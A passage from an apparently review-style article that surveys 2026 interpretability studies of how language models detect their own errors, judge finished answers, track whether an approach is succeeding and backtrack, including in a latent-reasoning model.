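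Phan and colleagues computed a "critique vector" by taking the average activation over the final answer in runs with silent recovery and subtracting the average in runs without an inserted error. The logit lens linked it to "Wait" in one model and to "wrongly" and "Nope" in another. Adding the vector made the models about 5 percentage points better at finding the faulty step in flawed solutions to Olympiad problems. In a few cases it also made them reject correct solutions. General doubt would make a model reject more solutions, whether flawed or correct, but wouldn't obviously help it find the faulty step. Still, the researchers didn't measure confidence, and the vector could partly represent a conflict between the final answer and the trace.

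### Judging a finished answer

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compared detected errors with undetected ones. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It then saw each answer again, judged whether it was correct and gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

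First-order confidence comes from the same process that selects the answer. The model always gave the answer it assigned the highest probability, so first-order confidence alone would give it no basis for judging a different answer better. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer, so it can conflict with the model's choice.

The results favour a second-order evaluation. The probability of the answer's tokens did not predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48), but verbal confidence did (0.74). Models cache an evaluation at the newline after the answer and use it when stating their confidence. A probe on that newline predicted rejection better still (0.89 or 0.96, depending on the analysis).

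The newline signal also had a causal role. In a patching test like the earlier one for verbal confidence, restoring the newline activation recovered about 74% of the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing the newline activation alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer contains much of the same information.

These findings don't separate error detection from low confidence as sharply as the title suggests. The newline probe's score correlated at 0.60 with verbal confidence, so a single evaluation could lead to both a low rating and a rejected answer. But among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, verbal confidence did not predict whether the new answer would be right (0.52), while the newline probe did slightly (0.61). The probe reached 0.77 in a 7-billion-parameter model. The activations therefore contain some information, missing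 from the confidence rating, about whether the model can fix an error.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to account for the signal. Kumaran and colleagues trained another probe to estimate how reliably the model knows the answer to each question. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the error-detection direction, with a cosine of 0.007. More convincingly, when they controlled for this estimate, the newline signal still helped predict which answers the model would change.

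They suggest that reasoning models may use the same signal after intermediate answers to trigger backtracking. This is a hypothesis, because neither model they studied was a reasoning model. If it is right, the trigger would be closely related to the evaluation that underlies the model's stated confidence. That would fit the upstream-cause account better than the separate-trigger account.

An internal error signal may also reflect only problem difficulty. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to detect wrong reasoning traces. In a 3-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, the probe gave wrong traces higher error scores than correct ones on the same problem (0.48 against 0.28). In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85 across problems, but its scores for correct and wrong traces didn't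 differ significantly within the 14 problems that had both. Removing the error direction from two models without reasoning training changed accuracy by only a few points, but the study didn't measure backtracking.

### Being on the right track

A model might also track whether its current approach is likely to succeed, which is broader than confidence in an answer or detecting an error. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, built a direction for this in Qwen3-8B without using examples of backtracking or stated confidence. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They computed the direction from the next paragraph the assistant writes after discovering the rule, subtracting the average activation before the paragraph satisfies the rule from the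 average afterwards.

On competition mathematics, projections onto this direction dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more and made it less likely to say that its answer would be correct, while steering towards high value did the opposite. The direction was not fitted to backtracking or stated confidence, but steering along it changed both. This would make sense if both depend on an estimate of success.

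The direction may partly encode position, because the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph. The comparison of traces with and without backtracking also pooled different problems, so problem difficulty could have lowered the projections in traces that backtracked. Difficulty can't easily explain the drop just before backtracking, but an upcoming "Wait" might.

Value can also change for reasons unrelated to correctness. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", which raised the projection when the model used that word. Copies told to use their preferred word in variable names then wrote fewer comments in their code, as models did when steered towards high value. If backtracking depends on the same signal, a model could persist with a bad approach because its wording resembles something that training rewarded, though Jiang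 and colleagues did not test this.

### Backtracking without words

Some models reason without writing anything, so a written "Wait" can't prompt them to reconsider. Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such model, Huginn, in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and passes its internal state through the same four layers repeatedly. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its output layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction. Cui and Ye recorded the probabilities of four answer options over 30 passes on 260 questions, with the options in 25 different orders.

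Cui and Ye counted a reversal as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes in a row and a different option later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases with plausible wrong options. For a question about what starfish are, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". The abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question in 72% of reversals. They compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so a third is probably the fairer baseline.

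The model switched to the correct answer in 52% of reversals, and accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a reversal than without one. A model can therefore change its answer without a written cue, and such changes can be useful. This weakens a general version of the surface-cue account, though a direction taken from written traces could still track the word "Wait".

The reversals could happen without error detection. A quick association between "starfish" and "fish" might dominate the early passes, until slower retrieval of the right category gradually outweighs it.

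Uncertainty is equally hard to establish as the cause. Entropy fell more slowly when the wrong options were plausible and stayed high when none of the options was correct. But for one option to overtake another, the two must have similar probabilities around the time of the switch. A reversal would therefore involve some uncertainty whatever caused it, so the timing of the uncertainty can't show whether it triggered the reversal.
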